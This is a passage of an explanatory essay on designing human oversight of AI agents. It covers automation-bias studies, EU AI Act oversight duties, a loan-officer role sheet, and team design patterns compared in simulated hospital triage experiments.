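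Results with professionals were less encouraging. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that trying to impose accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Only those who had internalised it did better, and they may simply have been more careful pilots to begin with.

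A later test was no more encouraging. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs using an AI dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. One group was told that such systems make errors, so checking was essential. Another was told that the law required them to check, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group received only basic instructions.

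The second group, who knew only that the law held them responsible, felt more responsible than the control group, averaging 3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale, but they did not check more. The group who knew that the dashboard could be wrong did check more. Both groups had been told to check, so the difference probably came from the reason they were given. Participants who looked more closely at the applicants' details also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

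This was a laboratory task with no real jobs at stake, and the responsibility question asked whether people had checked *because* they felt responsible, so it didn't separate the feeling from the behaviour. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to treat a stronger sense of responsibility as proof of better oversight. A role description should tell the person what the agent gets wrong as well as what they must answer for. Adding a second person may not help either. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

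### What EU law requires of the role

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act's high-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients.

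These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review gave both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The two articles cover authority, ability and information fairly well, but neither sets a minimum time per case. Unless a court decides that the necessary support includes time, a bank could give a trained officer with full authority more applications than she can read. The Act also doesn't require the overseer to feel responsible. The General Data Protection Regulation separately gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that have legal effects on them. Kupfer and colleagues argue that passively approving the machine's output does not provide the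 oversight this right requires.

### Duties for the rest of the team

A person can rarely secure her own training, time or information, so providing them has to be part of someone else's role. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) offer 24 guidelines for teams with agents built on large language models in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*. They drew these from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 papers, then revised them with ten more experts. Each guideline is for at least one of the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer and the organisation.

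Several of Yurrita and colleagues' guidelines concern the human's role. Teammates should inform each other about their capabilities and limitations. The organisation should train people and periodically audit the team. The agent's output should come with data sources and signs of uncertainty, so that the person can verify it. Yurrita and colleagues originally assigned another guideline to the person who works with the agent, but moved it to the designer because experts thought it might demand too much of lay people even after training, which is consistent with the ordering of responsibility and ability.

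The ten experts judged the guidelines against written scenarios, and no working team has tried them. The experts found them more relevant to workplaces than to consumer services such as travel booking. None of the 24 guideline titles concerns who answers for the team's decisions, so a designer has to decide that separately.

### A role sheet for a loan officer

Suppose a bank pairs a loan officer with an agent that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. The first draft of her role sheet might look like this, with invented numbers.

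| Entry | First draft |
|---|---|
| Answers for | Every approval and refusal, including those the agent recommended |
| Decides | Whether to lend, how much, and whether to ask for more documents |
| Does not decide | The agent's scoring rules, which the head of credit sets and answers for |
| Powers | Can overrule any recommendation without permission, and suspend the agent if an error recurs |
| Information | All the applicant's documents, the agent's main reasons, and a list of its known errors |
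| Time | 60 applications in four hours, or 4 minutes each |
| Answers to | The head of credit, and applicants who want to know why the bank refused them |

The officer's powers match her duties, and she has the documents she needs. To check whether she also has enough time, the bank asks experienced officers to read some applications closely enough to catch a misread payslip, and finds that each takes about 12 minutes. At that pace she can read about 20 applications in four hours, but she answers for 60.

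Suppose the agent overlooks an applicant's second income and recommends refusal. An officer working at the planned pace will usually miss the mistake. When the applicant complains, the bank's records will show that the officer had the payslip, could have overruled the agent, and approved the refusal anyway. The draft therefore puts her in a moral crumple zone, where she could be blamed for a mistake she had little chance of catching.

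The bank can fix this by dividing the 60 applications among three officers, who would then have 12 minutes for each one. More training, or a reminder that she is responsible, wouldn't give the officer those extra eight minutes. If three officers cost too much, the bank could let the agent decide some applications alone and make the head of credit answerable for those decisions. That would change who makes which decisions, and in the EU the bank would first have to confirm that data protection law allows it.

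Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers may anticipate what the people they answer to will think of an algorithm's advice, and that trying to please a third party can sometimes make decisions worse. If the head of credit demands a written justification only when the officer overrules the agent, following the agent becomes the safe choice even when a payslip contradicts its advice. The bank could instead pick a few decisions each week and ask for her reasons, whether she followed the agent or overruled it.

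## Choosing who makes which decisions

If the bank lets the agent decide some loan applications alone, the bank has to choose which ones, how the officer learns about the agent's decisions and whether she can reverse them. Designers can record such choices in a team design pattern, a reusable description of who does what in a team, who may overrule whom, and what the members tell each other and when. Van der Waa and colleagues tried three patterns in their triage simulation, each giving the agent more authority than the last. In decision support, the agent advises and the human decides everything. In dynamic task allocation, the human and the agent divide the decisions, and the human can change the division. In supervised autonomy, the human gives instructions beforehand and watches while the agent decides everything.

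### How to read a team design pattern

A pattern has a drawing and a table that lists the pattern's requirements and likely advantages and disadvantages. The drawing shows one or more phases of work, in which small figures hold up blocks that stand for tasks.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Round figure | A human |
| Angular figure | An agent |
| Blue block | A task that involves no moral values |
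| Red block | A moral task |
| Two figures under one block | They do the task jointly |
| Dashed arrow between figures | One watches the other |
| Solid arrow between phases | The next phase starts immediately |
| Dashed arrow between phases | The next phase starts days later or more |
| Agent without a heart | It has no model of moral values |
| Agent with half a heart | It can recognise a moral decision but not make one |
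| Agent with a full heart | It can recognise and make moral decisions |

Humans always have a full heart in these drawings. An agent with half a heart might recognise that a decision about who lives calls for moral judgement, but not know how to choose between two lives. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that half a heart requires a less sophisticated model than a full one.

The symbols vary a little between papers. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) also uses an arrow from a figure to a transition to show who starts the switch to the next phase. It separates direct work, which brings the team closer to its goal, from indirect work, such as supervising, explaining, standing by and handing tasks over. A designer should draw the indirect work too, because it takes the human's time even when the agent makes all the decisions.

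### Decision support

The agent first learns from how other people have triaged patients. When a new patient arrives, it estimates the chances of survival at home, on the ward and in intensive care, recommends one of these and states how confident it is. The doctor then decides. If she is about to choose differently, the agent explains why it did not recommend her choice. The agent needs no model of moral values because it only passes on what other people have tended to decide.

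When two patients need the last intensive care bed, the doctor sees the agent's recommendation for each and chooses who gets the bed. Nothing happens until she decides, so she has nothing to overrule. But the advice may not help her choose, because the agent could recommend intensive care for both patients. For the simulation, van der Waa and colleagues asked ten people without medical expertise to choose care for each of 16 patients as though there were no shortage of beds, so they never had to choose between patients. The agent recommended whatever most of them had chosen, or the next most popular option if there was no room.

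The design works only if the advice is accurate and the explanations reflect how the agent arrived at it. Otherwise, the doctor may follow bad advice without the explanation alerting her. Van der Waa and colleagues expected doctors to feel in complete control and supported by the people whose decisions were used to train the agent, but they also expected the advice to sway doctors without their noticing. Reading the explanations adds to the doctor's work, and she still has to make every decision, so decision support can't be used where decisions have to be faster than a person can make them. It remains an option where nobody can give the agent a usable model of moral values.

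The doctor will plausibly feel most responsible in this design, because she makes every decision. But she could still have little actual influence if she accepts nearly every recommendation.

### Dynamic task allocation

Before the shift, the doctor answers questions about her moral priorities, and the designer turns the answers into rules for the agent. During the shift, the agent judges whether each triage decision is morally sensitive. It assigns the sensitive ones to the doctor and the others to itself, and shows her the division. She can ask why it assigned a patient to her or to itself, or what it intends to do with its own patients, and she can move patients between the two lists. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) studies agents that divide decisions this way in firefighting.

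The agent recognises that two patients need the last bed and assigns both to the doctor. She sees their records and the agent's reason for passing them on, and decides who gets the bed. Meanwhile, the agent keeps triaging the other patients. If a third one needs intensive care before another bed is free, it assigns that patient to the doctor too. She can also take over any of the agent's patients before it acts.

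She can change the division in either direction, so she could also give the two patients back to the agent, which is not equipped to choose between them. A hospital that wants her to be responsible for the choice should probably prevent this. It should also consider that the agent's routine decisions can create her dilemmas. If two beds are free and the agent gives one to a patient who plainly needs it, she will have to choose which of the next two patients gets the other.

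The agent in the simulation recognised fewer dilemmas than this description suggests. It gave each patient a base score of 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each priority that the human had stated. It assigned patients with a total of 2.5 or more to intensive care. If two patients had the same score and only one bed was free, the agent left the decision to the human.

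Suppose both patients have severe symptoms, and the doctor's only stated priority is to favour patients with children. A father scores 3.25 and a childless patient scores 2.75. Both need intensive care, but their scores no longer tie, so under the published rule the agent would not refer them to the doctor. If the agent followed the scores, the father would get the bed because he had children, which is the kind of decision the design is supposed to leave to a human. It would have been safer for the agent to refer every case in which more patients needed a bed than there were beds, which it could identify just by counting.

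The design requires the agent's model of values to be accurate enough for it to recognise sensitive decisions, and its explanations to be accurate enough for the doctor to notice when it has missed one. If both fail, the agent makes moral decisions that nobody designed it to make. Van der Waa and colleagues expected the design to reduce the doctor's workload and leave her more time for difficult cases. But checking how decisions are divided also takes time, and if she doesn't have enough, she may feel in control merely because she *could* intervene. The design is also unsuitable if the connection between her and the agent is unreliable or if sensitive decisions cannot wait for her.

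The doctor will probably feel less responsible for the agent's patients than for her own. Her sense of responsibility may also depend on who proposes the division. In a later version of the simulation by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), the human assigns some patients to the agent. A doctor who has chosen to delegate a patient might feel more responsible for the result than one who has left the agent's proposal unchanged, but testing this would require a direct comparison.

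### Supervised autonomy

This design also begins with questions about the doctor's priorities, but the agent then triages every patient. The doctor watches and can ask for an explanation of any decision, but she cannot reverse it. After the shift or another fixed period, she can revise her answers based on what she has seen, and the cycle starts again. The agent needs a full heart because it makes the moral decisions as well as recognising them.

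When the two patients tie, the agent gives the bed to the first. The doctor set the priorities beforehand by answering a questionnaire. She sees the result and can find out which facts weighed most, but she can only change her answers for next time. In the simulation, the questionnaire covered only age, profession, gender and whether the patient had children. She could change an answer so that a similar pair would no longer tie, but she couldn't change how the agent resolved ties. A better procedure would be to show her a few ties before the shift and ask her how the agent should resolve them.

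The advantage of supervised autonomy is that no patient gets worse while waiting for the doctor, and the team can continue when she is out of contact. Van der Waa and colleagues mention missile defence, where humans are too slow, and underground search and rescue, where communication is unreliable. Supervised autonomy mainly requires a model of values that is rich and accurate enough for the agent to act on. In their 2020 paper, van der Waa and colleagues thought no one could yet build a fully autonomous version effectively. Agents have become far more capable since then, but a capable agent can still have a poor model of what a particular doctor values.

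This design is unsuitable if the team must be able to stop a bad decision before it takes effect. If a doctor sees the agent give a bed to the wrong patient, she can only correct the questionnaire, which may improve decisions on the next shift but comes too late for the patient who needed the bed. She will probably feel less responsible than in the other two designs, since she makes no decisions during the task. She might feel more responsible if she recognised her own priorities in what the agent did.

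### Making a moral decision together

The three designs assign each decision to either the human or the agent, but in some patterns the two work on a moral decision together. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes one such pattern. The machine might compare possible courses of action and estimate the harm to civilians, while the human decides what to do. The paper insists that the human must make all the moral decisions, so the machine's contribution is limited to analysis.

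A machine can contribute moral information too. In an example from the 2020 paper by van der Waa and colleagues, a surgeon interrupts a robot to deal with a complication. The patient had said before the operation that some losses in quality of life would be unacceptable, and the robot recognises that the obvious treatment could cause such a loss. It reminds the surgeon of what the patient said and explains how each option would affect the patient's life afterwards. The surgeon still makes the decision, but is less likely to decide on instinct.

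The same paper describes a more demanding pattern, coactive moral decision-making, in which the human is on standby and may be doing unrelated work. The agent does the task and watches for moral decisions. When one comes up, it brings the human up to date, explains what is at stake and takes part in the decision, for instance by ruling out options or suggesting one. In the hospital, it might rule out options that break the triage guidelines and then leave the doctor to choose between the two patients.

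This saves the doctor from following every case, but she then depends on the agent for nearly everything she knows about the decision. If the agent wrongly excludes an option, she may never consider it. For this reason, Van der Waa and colleagues worry that the pattern could widen the responsibility gap. One precaution would be to show the doctor the excluded options and let her restore them.

### Handing a decision over

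A handover can start when either the human or the drone recognises a moral issue. In one military pattern, a drone searches an area on its own while a human watches what it sees. If civilians appear, the human takes over and decides whether the drone should stay low for a thorough search or fly higher to protect their privacy. In a variant, the drone recognises the moral issue itself but still leaves the decision to the human.

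When the human has to notice which decisions are moral ones, the machine needs no model of values, but the human has to pay attention all the time. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that too much work can prevent her from understanding what is happening, while too little can make her drowsy or distracted. In either case, the machine will make moral decisions by default because nobody interrupts it. They warn that the human may become an "ethical scapegoat", a danger much like Elish's moral crumple zone. If the machine recognises moral decisions instead, the human can stop watching for them, but she then starts each decision knowing little about it.

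*Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) puts a separate handover phase between manual and autonomous work. While the machine works autonomously, the human keeps a small part of her attention on it so that she is ready to take over. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent has to allow for slow responses and for actions already underway.

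To decide who gets the last bed, the doctor needs more than a warning with two patients' names. She needs to know how ill each patient is, how long each can wait, and whether the agent has already reserved the bed or started to move someone. The designer also has to decide what happens if she doesn't answer.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for teams that supervise uncrewed naval boats. The system it describes carries out routine manoeuvres by itself and informs the operator afterwards, so that she can override them if that is still physically possible. It waits for her approval before taking safety-critical actions. Before the mission, the team can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission.

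However, the mode that van Tuijn and colleagues describe as human-approved also lets the system act once a visible countdown has run out. An action could then count as approved even though the operator was busy elsewhere and never saw it. Such a countdown may be reasonable for a manoeuvre that somebody can reverse, but in the hospital it would let the agent fill the last bed while the doctor was resuscitating another patient. It would be better to send an unanswered request to a second doctor, and to make that doctor's duty explicit in advance. Van Tuijn and colleagues developed the design with a total of four naval experts and acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated its claimed benefits. They also list a risk of mode confusion, in which the operator misunderstands whether she or the system is in control.

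### Deciding before the task begins

If there will be no time for a handover, people can make some of the moral decisions beforehand. Before the drone takes off, for example, someone can forbid it to fly low over civilians. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control. People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about the situation. So the 2023 study recommends making moral decisions as early as possible and leaving room for late adjustments. In one of its patterns, a human decides beforehand and again when the machine is about to act.

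Eight soldiers tried a simulated search and rescue mission with robots, and their comments illustrate why neither prior control nor control during the mission is sufficient on its own. Several considered human control important but did not want to have to approve many of the robot's actions, which favours prior control. But participants also said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, and more instructions beforehand would not have solved that problem.

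It can be hard to tell whether a machine is making a moral decision or carrying out one a human has already made. A guided torpedo carries out its crew's decision. The distinction is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain ship, or an uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to judge how freely the machine can interpret its orders.

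*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns and the mental demands that each form of control places on people.

| Pattern | How humans exercise control | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs the machine during the task | An accurate picture of the current situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
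| Distributed real-time | Several people direct it together | A complete picture between them, though each may have only part | The crew of a Reaper drone |
| Prior | People give detailed instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee every moral risk | A Harpy munition, which searches for a certain type of radar for up to two hours |
| Goal-based | People give the machine a goal beforehand | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine will pursue the goal | A navigation system that plans its own route |
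| Teaming | Human and machine coordinate when necessary | Trust that the machine has earned over time | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

Decision support uses real-time control, while supervised autonomy relies on prior control. Meaningful control requires foresight, which explains what went wrong with the tie. In one of the paper's examples, somebody plans a drone's route over a village to avoid sacred buildings, but the drone then meets a funeral procession. Because the planner had not foreseen this, they may have lost meaningful control, even though the drone followed its instructions perfectly. A doctor who never considered ties may have lost meaningful control for the same reason.

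Van Diggelen and colleagues regard none of the five patterns as superior, but think designers need a compelling reason to move down the table. Good reasons include a fast pace, unreliable communication, a need for radio silence, and more machines than people can direct. Unpredictable or risky tasks favour the patterns nearer the top. The researchers also argue that responsibility becomes harder to assign further down, because more parties may share control and people who control a machine indirectly can evade responsibility more easily. They do not test this argument about how people may behave.

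### A procedure for choosing a design

Designers of teams outside the military could also follow this advice, starting with decision support and giving the agent more authority only when the conditions require it. It is best to do this separately for each type of decision, since a team may need one design for routine cases and another for deciding who gets the last bed.

1. Decide whether a human must be able to stop the decision before it takes effect. If so, rule out supervised autonomy for that decision.
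2. Compare how long the decision can wait with how long a person needs to understand it and make it. If it cannot wait that long, people have to make the moral choices beforehand.
3. Check whether the agent can reach the person reliably throughout the task. If not, both decision support and dynamic task allocation will fail when the connection does.
4. Calculate the person's workload, including the time for checking what the agent does.
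5. Test the agent's model of values on cases that people have already judged, including ties and other awkward ones. If it cannot recognise moral decisions, a human has to look at every case. If it can recognise them but makes them badly, dynamic task allocation is possible. Supervised autonomy requires it to do both well.

For dynamic task allocation, the workload is manageable only if

N × (m × d + (1 − m) × r) ≤ T

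N decisions arrive in T minutes, and the agent passes a share m of them to the human. She needs d minutes to make a decision and r minutes to check one that the agent made.

Suppose 30 patients arrive in an hour and the doctor needs five minutes for each. Under decision support she would have 150 minutes of work, so the hospital would need at least three doctors. If the agent passes her six of the patients and she checks each of the other 24 for 30 seconds, she has 42 minutes of work. If each check takes 90 seconds, she has 66 minutes of work and cannot keep up. Each check can take at most 75 seconds, and she would need to be somewhat faster than that because patients do not arrive at regular intervals.

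A doctor who cannot keep up with the agent's decisions will probably stop checking them. In practice, the agent would then make the decisions about its patients on its own. The hospital would have ended up with something close to supervised autonomy without testing whether the agent's model of values was good enough for that. Asking her for more approvals would only add to her workload.

The procedure points to dynamic task allocation for the last bed because the hospital needs to be able to stop a bad choice, the patients can probably wait a few minutes, and the agent can detect the conflict by counting beds. The agent could handle routine cases itself and set cases like this one so that only the doctor can decide. A cut-off for less obvious cases, such as a predicted score for moral sensitivity, needs separate evidence to support it.

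If a decision cannot wait, must be reversible by a human and depends on values that the agent handles badly, no design will be acceptable until the designer changes the conditions, for instance by adding staff or restricting where the agent works. The navy's Goalkeeper system shoots down missiles autonomously only when they are fast, incoming and over open waters, where the targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that some systems may not be acceptable under any conditions, which amounts to a ban.

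The procedure can rule out unworkable designs, but it cannot predict whether a person will feel responsible in the one that remains. Simulated triage offers some evidence on this, but it may not apply to a bank. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams, identified five distinct types of team, and questioned whether findings about one type apply to another. The bank should therefore test the design with its own loan officers, at the pace the job will require.

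## What simulated hospital triage showed about the three team designs

Two experiments compared decision support, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy in a simulated hospital. Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed seven health professionals who tried the designs in November 2020. Three months later, five of the same researchers repeated the comparison with 21 people who had no medical training. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. The professionals described how responsible they felt, but they were too few to support firm conclusions. The experiment with lay participants was larger and better controlled, but the researchers averaged the answers about responsibility with those to other questions.

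### The task

In each round, 16 patients with a dangerous virus arrived at an emergency unit that had too few beds. The participant or the agent had to send each patient to intensive care, to a ward or home. The lay participants had three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Clicking on a patient opened a card showing the severity of the symptoms, the patient's fitness, and personal details such as age, profession and family situation. Patients got worse while they waited, so the longer a participant spent deciding about one patient, the worse the others became.

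The experimenters gave participants a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines for such a crisis and told them to follow their own moral values where the guidelines had no clear answer. Everyone did one round alone before working with an agent. The professionals then tried the designs in a fixed order, from decision support to supervised autonomy, whereas the lay participants tried them in random order. The professionals found the simulation fairly realistic, rating it about 76 out of 100 both for its resemblance to real triage and for the stress it created, though two thought the patients arrived too fast.

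### How two answers could change a patient's care

In the professionals' last two rounds, the agent scored patients from 1 to 3 for their symptoms and adjusted the score by 0.25 for each stated priority. Patients needed 2.5 points for intensive care and 1.5 for a ward bed, and the agent sent everyone else home.

Suppose a doctor favours patients under 60 and patients with children. A 45-year-old mother with average symptoms matches both priorities:

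2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5

She qualifies for intensive care. A childless man of 70 with the same symptoms matches neither:

2 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.5

He only just qualifies for the ward. If the doctor had stated no priorities, both patients would have scored 2 and gone to the ward.

The priorities could outweigh the symptoms. If the doctor also favoured women, the mother would score 2.75, while a childless man of 70 with severe symptoms would score 2.25. She would qualify for intensive care and he would not, although he was sicker.

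A single priority, however, never changed the care a patient qualified for, because 0.25 points were not enough to cross a threshold. It could only create or break a tie. A doctor who stated one priority might therefore have watched a whole round without seeing her answer make any difference. This may help explain why none of the professionals felt that the questionnaire gave them control over the agent, although van der Waa and colleagues do not report how many priorities each person stated.

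The lay participants' agent also took fitness into account, and it required 3 points for intensive care and 2 for the ward. A participant's priorities could still decide whether a patient got a bed at all. In an example from Van den Bosch and colleagues, a participant favours older patients, women, married people and care workers. A married 62-year-old nurse and a single 28-year-old male librarian both have average symptoms and low fitness. The nurse scores 2.6 and goes to the ward, while the librarian scores 1.2 and goes home.

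When this agent shared the patients with a participant, it referred patients to the participant if their scores were within half a point of each other. This was an improvement on referring only exact ties. For example, if a participant favoured parents, a married father would score 0.4 points more than an otherwise identical childless patient, so the agent would refer both to the participant.

### What seven health professionals felt

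The professionals thought aloud as they worked and answered interview questions afterwards. They also rated their agreement with statements such as "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" on a scale from 1 to 5, mainly so that the interviewer could ask about their ratings.

| Design | Average responsibility rating | What the professionals said in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 4.58 | Most felt responsible for giving every patient the best possible care |
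| Dynamic task allocation | 4.16 | They did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions |
| Supervised autonomy | Not reported | They did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions, and felt less responsible for the patients than in the other designs |

The difference between the two ratings is very small. After decision support, four people answered 5 and three answered 4. One of the seven then missed dynamic task allocation because of a technical problem, and an average of 4.16 fits six answers that add up to 25. The same six people would have given a total of 27 or 28 after decision support. If two or three of them chose an answer one point lower the second time, that would account for the whole difference. (The interview results for dynamic task allocation nevertheless describe seven people, which van der Waa and colleagues do not explain.)

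The statement was also about the patients rather than the agent. A doctor can feel strongly responsible for her patients' well-being without feeling responsible for the agent's decisions. The high rating for dynamic task allocation is therefore compatible with what the professionals said in the interviews.

Decision support gave participants the strongest sense of control, and all of them thought their decisions had been consistent with the guidelines and their own values. But many took the agent's disagreement as a sign that they should change their decision. The agent's advice came from ten people without medical expertise, but the participants assumed it represented what doctors generally do. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best."

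In a related experiment, *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compared an agent that gave sound advice with one that gave biased advice. The exploratory results suggest that participants may not have had enough control to correct the bias. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis on the same kind of triage task, reports a similar result for an agent that did not explain its advice. A doctor who makes every decision and feels responsible for all of them may therefore still pass on the agent's mistakes.

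With dynamic task allocation, the work felt faster, and everyone valued being able to overrule how the agent divided the patients. But five people found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because each bed the agent filled left them one fewer to assign. The other two had noticed that the agent followed their priorities, and they relied on it to handle its own patients. Neither group was in a good position to supervise the agent, because the first was overloaded and the second, though comfortable, largely left it to itself.

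Supervised autonomy made all the participants uncomfortable, and they wanted to be able to overrule the agent. One did not feel part of a team because they had no say in its decisions. Three understood the agent's reasoning and trusted it more as a result, but one person accepted that the agent had followed the stated priorities and still disagreed with some of its decisions. Even with an explanation, that person could not change anything before the next round.

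The professionals did not read most of the explanations. The text took too long to read while patients were waiting, and one person calculated that reading a single explanation during supervised autonomy meant missing three other patients. The professionals learned more from watching what the agent did. Afterwards, they rated the explanations moderately useful, with an average of 3.38 out of 5 for decision support. These ratings are weak evidence that the explanations worked, because people had barely used them.

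Decision support was evidently popular with the professionals and supervised autonomy was not, but it is unclear how many preferred each design. Van der Waa and colleagues first report that three preferred decision support and two wanted a combination of decision support and dynamic task allocation. They later write that all seven preferred decision support, and then that five ranked it first. Some of these figures may come from different questions, but they cannot all be correct as overall preferences. Six people liked supervised autonomy least. The seventh favoured it only if the human could overrule the agent, which would have made it a different design.

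The fixed order could have contributed to that. Most of the professionals had worked through 48 patients by the time they reached supervised autonomy, so they may have been tired. They had also just got used to being able to overrule the agent, and losing that power may have bothered them more than if they had never had it.

### What changed with 21 lay participants

The random order largely removes this problem from comparisons between the three designs. Comparisons with working alone still have it, because everyone did that round first, when they had less practice.

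| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Moral load | Lower under supervised autonomy than in any other round |
| Self-rated control | No significant difference |
| Contentment with the team's decisions | No significant difference |
| Compliance with the guidelines | 54% overall, and highest with dynamic task allocation |
| Surviving patients | More with decision support and dynamic task allocation than with supervised autonomy |
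| Agreement with the participant's own moral priorities | Close to zero in every round |

#### Moral load and responsibility

Moral load meant the effort of considering and applying moral principles. Van den Bosch and colleagues measured it by averaging participants' agreement with four statements. One was "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients", nearly the same statement the professionals had rated. The other three were about choices that participants had to make when the guidelines were inconclusive, choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, and choices that made them uncomfortable.

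Someone who watches an agent make all the choices will probably disagree with the last three statements, however responsible she feels. Suppose she answers 4 to every statement after decision support, but after supervised autonomy she answers 4 to the statement about responsibility and 3 to the others. Her moral load falls from 4 to 3.25, although she feels as responsible as before. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not report the answers about responsibility separately, so the lower moral load does not establish that supervised autonomy made people feel less responsible.

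It also isn't clear whether a lower moral load is good. It may mean that the agent has spared a doctor some distress, or that she has stopped thinking of the patients as her responsibility. The questionnaires reflect this ambiguity. Van der Waa and colleagues included responsibility in a questionnaire about control. The later experiment used nearly the same eight statements but split them into four about control and four about moral load, with responsibility in the second group.

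#### Did the participants feel in control?

The four remaining statements covered keeping an overview, time pressure and how well the team had distributed care, but not whether participants could steer the agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone could feel they had no control over the agent's decisions and still think it had distributed care well.

The ratings did not differ significantly between the rounds. The test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, so differences at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the designs had no effect. With data from only 19 people, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, so the result is not evidence that the designs gave people equal control. Participants sounded less confident in their remarks than in their ratings. Many told the experimenter that the task was difficult, and some worried whether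 they had done the right thing.

Participants who received advice or assigned patients to the agent did not rate their control significantly higher, but a designer who read only the paper's abstract could easily assume that they had. The abstract states that these participants "were able to exercise more control". This is true in the sense that these designs let them make decisions during the task. Their teams also complied better with the guidelines, which may be a sign of greater control.

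The paper's conclusion has a similar problem. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe their measures of subjective control as sensitive enough to detect differences between the designs, but the differences they mention are that participants found supervised autonomy less believable, less engaging and less morally demanding. These are useful findings about how people experience a design, but they don't measure feelings of control, since a person can feel fully in control of a task that bores her.

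#### Compliance with the guidelines

To measure compliance, the researchers asked an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience which of the three kinds of care would comply with the guidelines for each of 64 patients. He did not consider how many beds were free, so full compliance was often impossible, and overall compliance of 54% does not mean that participants were careless.

Some participants seem to have broken the guidelines on purpose. A severely ill but otherwise fit patient should have gone to intensive care, but a participant who expected worse cases might choose the ward to save the bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues think such decisions may have improved compliance for the group as a whole, but they could not determine who used this strategy or whether it worked.

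Teams complied best when the participant and the agent divided the patients. Compliance was significantly lower with decision support, and significantly lower still with supervised autonomy, where the agent decided everything. Compliance in that design was not significantly higher than when participants had worked alone, even though working alone was their first attempt.

This is the best evidence in either experiment for dynamic task allocation, but it is about the quality of the decisions, not how people felt about them. The reported results also do not separate the agent's decisions from the human's, so the agent may have done well with the easy patients, the participants may have used the extra time to think about the difficult ones, or both.

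#### Survival

Significantly more patients survived for one simulated day with decision support and with dynamic task allocation than with supervised autonomy. The difference between supervised autonomy and working alone was not quite significant (p = 0.06). These results depend on a simple model of how patients' health changes, which the researchers do not claim is medically valid.

Even so, the results are surprising, because supervised autonomy should have spared patients the wait for a human, yet fewer survived. One possible reason is that the agent considered each patient separately. It gave a free intensive care bed to any patient who qualified, whereas a human could keep the bed for someone who would need it more. If so, a hospital would gain little from an agent's speed until the agent could also plan ahead.

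#### Moral priorities

The researchers also checked whether the team's decisions followed each participant's stated priorities. They scored a decision +1 if it was consistent with those priorities, −1 if inconsistent and 0 if unrelated. The average scores were all close to zero, ranging from −0.22 with dynamic task allocation to 0.12 with decision support.

Van den Bosch and colleagues think their questions were too simple to bring out people's considered moral values. This may well be true, but it does not explain the average of −0.14 for supervised autonomy. In that round, the agent's scores incorporated the participant's own answers, so its decisions should have agreed with those answers even if the answers were a poor guide to the person's values.

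The way decisions were counted is a likelier cause. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient home counted as inconsistent, even if that patient had only mild symptoms and did not need a bed. The agent gave more weight to symptoms than to marital status, as any sensible doctor would. The near-zero averages therefore do not show that people lacked moral control over the team.

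### Involvement and the power to overrule

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible for an agent's decisions to the extent that they are involved in them. Consistent with this, several lay participants told the experimenter that they felt less involved when the agent decided everything. But the designs differed in several ways at once, including who made the decisions, whether the human could overrule them, how quickly they were made and what information the agent provided. For example, five of the professionals missed the statistics from decision support when they moved on to dynamic task allocation. Any of these differences could have affected how responsible participants felt.

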